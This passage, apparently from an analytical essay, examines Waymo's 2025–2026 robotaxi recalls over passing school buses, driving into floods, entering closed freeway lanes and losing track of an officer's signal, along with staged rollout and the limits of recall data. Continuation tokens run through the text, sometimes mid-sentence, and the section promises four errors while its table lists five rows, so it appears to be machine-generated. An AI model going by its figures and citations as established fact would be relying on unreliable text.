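Waymo leaves new cities out of the comparison until it has driven enough miles there. In September 2025, it excluded Atlanta, which had no reported crashes, and Mountain View, which had two that damaged only property (Waymo, 2025). This is statistically sound, but the average then leaves out the cities where the service is newest. Later that month, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off.

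### Four errors

That error was one of four that led Waymo to file recalls. Each recall meant a public report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, plus a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. Waymo owns the cars, so none had to go to a dealer.

| Error | Recall | Vehicles | Waymo's remedy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
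| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Update, 5–17 November 2025 | More violations, up to March 2026 |
| Driving into flood water | April 2026 | 3,791 | Restrictions from 20 April 2026 | Cars stuck in Atlanta on 20 May |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | June 2026 | 3,871 | Update, 16–29 June 2026 | At least 11 more incidents |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; update in development | Too early to judge |
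| Losing track of an officer's signal | November 2026 | 4,488 | Update, mid-September to 6 November 2026 | Too early to judge |

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so this condition was foreseeable, and Waymo had designed its software to handle it. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that an update caused the fault.

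The software had a feature that kept the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. Testing the feature and the new predictions separately might not have revealed the problem. Similarly, testing one change at a time gave poor forecasts for robot policies that faced two changes at once.

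Waymo could have looked for the fault by running the new release on recordings of earlier encounters with school buses. Waymo uses such replays but has not disclosed how this release performed on them.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first failure it knows of came on 22 September. Waymo detected that failure through its own monitoring, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about the car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concludes that similar incidents had probably already happened.

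Waymo links 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault. Its safety chief said that the cars handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. At 2,000 a week, the cars would have had about 14,000 encounters in those seven weeks, and roughly one in 1,200 would have led to a citation. The error was therefore systematic but occurred only when some further condition was met, such as the car predicting that the bus was about to move.

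The update reached every car by 17 November, but violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, including one after the update, and that Atlanta's schools knew of six. By late January, the Austin total was at least 24.

At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause, an error by the human backup. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation board, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

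Waymo argues that its cars do better than people around school buses, citing the more than 10,000 violations a year that human drivers in Austin used to commit. A fair comparison would also need the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If there were again 2,000 encounters a week, 20 weeks of school without a violation would put the rate below about one in 13,000, by the rule of three. But some violations may not lead to citations. The bus in January had cameras that film passing cars, and a violation near a bus without them might go unrecorded. If only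 half the violations led to citations, the bound would be about one in 6,700.

Waymo's cars encountered more school buses after the company expanded into Austin and Atlanta, but the fault was in software that ran on the whole fleet. The fault also had almost no effect on Waymo's average. The two school districts had recorded about 30 violations by January. If each one had injured a child, Waymo's injury crashes through March would have risen from about 155 to 185, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have been 79% instead of 82%.

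### Flooded roads

Waymo had also considered floods, and showed a simulated flooded cul-de-sac when it announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept going, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

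The February video shows that Waymo could generate a flooded street and knew that flooding was worth simulating. Flooding was therefore a known hazard in ISO 21448's terms. The video doesn't show that Waymo had tested its driving software in many simulated floods, or that it had predicted this failure and accepted the risk. A cul-de-sac is also a poor substitute for the higher-speed roads covered by the recall. The car on 20 April had detected the water, so a useful simulation would have needed to test whether the car stopped after detecting it.

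There had also been a real warning on 4 April, when another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water, according to Traffic Technology Today. Waymo's chronology in the recall report starts with the later incident.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather data and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads when and where the risk of flooding was raised. This relied on forecasting where the water would be. On 20 May, a sudden storm flooded Atlanta before the National Weather Service issued any alert and before Waymo's other triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The flooding also submerged several ordinary cars.

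One passenger's Waymo got stuck three times in one day during flash floods in Atlanta, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car pulled into a flooded church car park, drove into a flooded street at normal speed, and later took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. Customer service agents had to reverse it out of the water twice. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods unrelated to the weather, such as a burst water main.

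Waymo then suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that the company did the same in November, when heavy rain caused local flooding around San Francisco. Waymo can stop the whole service without knowing which streets will flood, but someone still has to give the order in time.

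Waymo's expansion probably increased its cars' exposure to flooded roads. By March 2026, Waymo had driven 80.6 million driverless miles in Phoenix and only 5.4 million in Atlanta. Phoenix is a desert city, so the miles driven there offered relatively few chances to see how the cars handle floods.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its managers expected freeways to bring new difficulties. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Tekedra Mawakana, the co-chief executive, as saying that "the edge cases are different" there, and reports that an engineering director mentioned construction and police activity. Both conditions did cause trouble, but this was the least demanding grade of forecast, with no public estimate of how often the cars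 would fail.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events involving Waymo cars in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures and their response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

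All 13 events happened on three days, as one would expect when copies of the same software encounter the same roadworks. This clustering makes the failure rate harder to estimate. If the 13 events were independent, the margin of error would be about 54% of the estimated rate, but if each day counts as a single event, it is larger than the estimate. In an earlier case, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart because both misjudged how it would move while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024).

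In June, Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow down near them. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that in August it expanded its service area in California.

The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises recall 26E086, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

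California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes the two events that led to the ban. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other cities too.

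The June fix did not remove the error, but it may have reduced it. Checking this would require comparing failures per closure encountered before and after the update, and the June report gives only the failures. The autumn incidents may also have involved different kinds of closure. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times reports that Waymo attributes them to unusual circumstances. A repair can work for the layouts that engineers studied and fail on others.

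The public learned of the spring events partly from a passenger, Elliot Slade, who told CBS News that his Waymo sped through a construction zone with police chasing it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Koopman notes that Waymo issued recalls for school buses, floods and construction zones only after prominent news stories, although each problem had already occurred several times. He adds that this doesn't prove the stories caused the recalls. Waymo's safety committee was reviewing the Phoenix events by 20 April, according to the company's report, so Waymo knew of the problem well before the public did.

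### An officer's hand signal

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the junction appeared clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' summary of recall 26E087.

Any driving school would expect learners to obey an officer's signals, so the need to do so was foreseeable. The difficult part was remembering the signal after the officer disappeared from view. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and found that the lowest average score was for keeping track of things out of sight. They did not test driving software, but their result suggests a test that Waymo could have staged cheaply, with an actor in uniform and a lorry driving past to block the view.

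A crash revealed this fault. The published account doesn't connect it with a new city or type of road, although a larger fleet will encounter more officers. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall followed on 19 November and covers 4,488 cars. Installation had been complete for less than two weeks by then, which is too little time to tell whether the update works in rare cases.

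Three of the four errors happened after the car had started to respond correctly. It had stopped or slowed for the bus, slowed for the water or obeyed the officer. A test would have missed all three errors if it checked only whether the software detected the hazard, or if it ended as soon as the car reacted. A simulated encounter would have to continue until the bus drove off or the officer waved the car on to reveal these faults.

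### Restricted operation and staged expansion

A company can limit the harm from failures it has not foreseen by restricting where and when its machines operate, then relaxing the limits in stages. Each stage provides real evidence about new conditions while few people are exposed. The number of failures to expect before a repair is roughly

encounters per week × failure rate × weeks until the repair.

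Releasing new software to part of a fleet first limits the damage from a rare fault more reliably than it reveals the fault. With the assumed 2,000 school bus encounters a week and one citation per 1,200 encounters, the full fleet would receive about 15 citations in the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November. If only a tenth of the fleet had received the new release, the expected number would have been 1.5. But over four weeks, that tenth would have had only about 800 encounters and a roughly even chance of at least one citation.

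Waymo expands its service area in stages. Starting in August 2024, it extended service south from San Francisco, reaching Mountain View in June 2025 and San Jose that November. This protects people in new areas from problems that appear early in existing ones. It does little against a faulty update that goes to every city within a few weeks, as the August 2025 release did, so updates also need to be released in stages.

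Restrictions also differ in how much they depend on prediction. Keeping cars out of mapped construction zones works only if the map is complete, and avoiding likely floods only if the warning comes before the flooding. Koopman argues that such narrow restrictions are hard to get right, and the events in May support him. A ban on all freeway driving doesn't require predicting where construction zones will be. California regulators gained the power to impose targeted restrictions of this kind in April 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), and the November order allowed service on ordinary streets to continue.

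In November 2025, the Austin school district proposed another broad restriction. It asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses. A district spokesperson said Waymo refused. A pause would have prevented most of the later violations without anyone having to understand the fault.

Waymo has a reasonable argument against a pause, because some passengers would have travelled in cars with human drivers instead. By Waymo's figures, average human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If that difference holds near schools in the morning, a long pause could cause more injuries than it prevents. But the figure is an average over all hours and streets, and it doesn't measure how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers around stopped school buses. By the same figure, a pause of a few weeks while engineers tested the fix would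 have led to few extra injuries.

During a restriction, the company also stops collecting evidence about the condition its cars avoid. Waymo's answer is to keep testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Other operators and robots

Other companies have had similar trouble, though there is less public data to compare it with. At least a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, Semafor reports, and a power cut in San Francisco in 2025 left Waymo cars standing in the middle of streets. In both cases, copies of the same system failed together. A stopped car can block an ambulance even if it hits nobody.

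Tesla's record is much shorter. NHTSA opened an investigation into its Cybercab one day after the service began in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. An investigation does not establish fault, and one day of service is far too little to estimate a crash rate.

Much can depend on whether a driverless-car company is honest about its crashes. In 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-taxi company, struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, then dragged the person along the road. According to CNN, state and federal agencies found that Cruise had not been forthcoming about the dragging. California took away Cruise's permits, and the company stopped testing nationwide.

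There is even less public evidence about robots. Neither the Mercedes-Benz pilot nor Figure's home trials, described in the first section, came with a dated list of failures like the one in a Waymo recall report.

### Limits of the public record

Most of the detailed evidence about Waymo comes from the company itself. In its school bus report, Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, but the Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November 2025. These numbers need not conflict, since some violations may have had other causes, but Waymo decided which ones to attribute to the fault.

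A recall can also come months after the fault is fixed. Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that Waymo finished updating the cars in December 2024 but did not issue the recall until May 2025. Anyone judging the software by its recalls in early 2025 would have missed this fault.

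Human help also makes the record harder to interpret. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance workers. When a remote worker correctly identifies a school bus that the software could not identify with confidence, the crash statistics show only a safe trip. To predict how the software would perform with fewer remote workers, a forecaster would need to know how often it requested help and what it would have done without an answer.

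The most important missing evidence is what Waymo expected to happen. The recall report is consistent with three explanations. If Waymo's engineers never simulated a deep flood on a fast road, the remedy would be a wider search for failures. If they simulated one and the car stopped, the remedy would be a better simulator. If the simulated car drove on and they judged the event too rare to delay a release, the remedy would be a different decision about acceptable risk.

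Recall records also omit failures that forecasts prevented. Suppose one company's tests find 96 of 100 serious faults before release, and another's find one of five. If both companies fix what they find, four serious faults remain in each company's cars. Their recall records could then look identical, even though the first company found a much larger share of its faults in advance.
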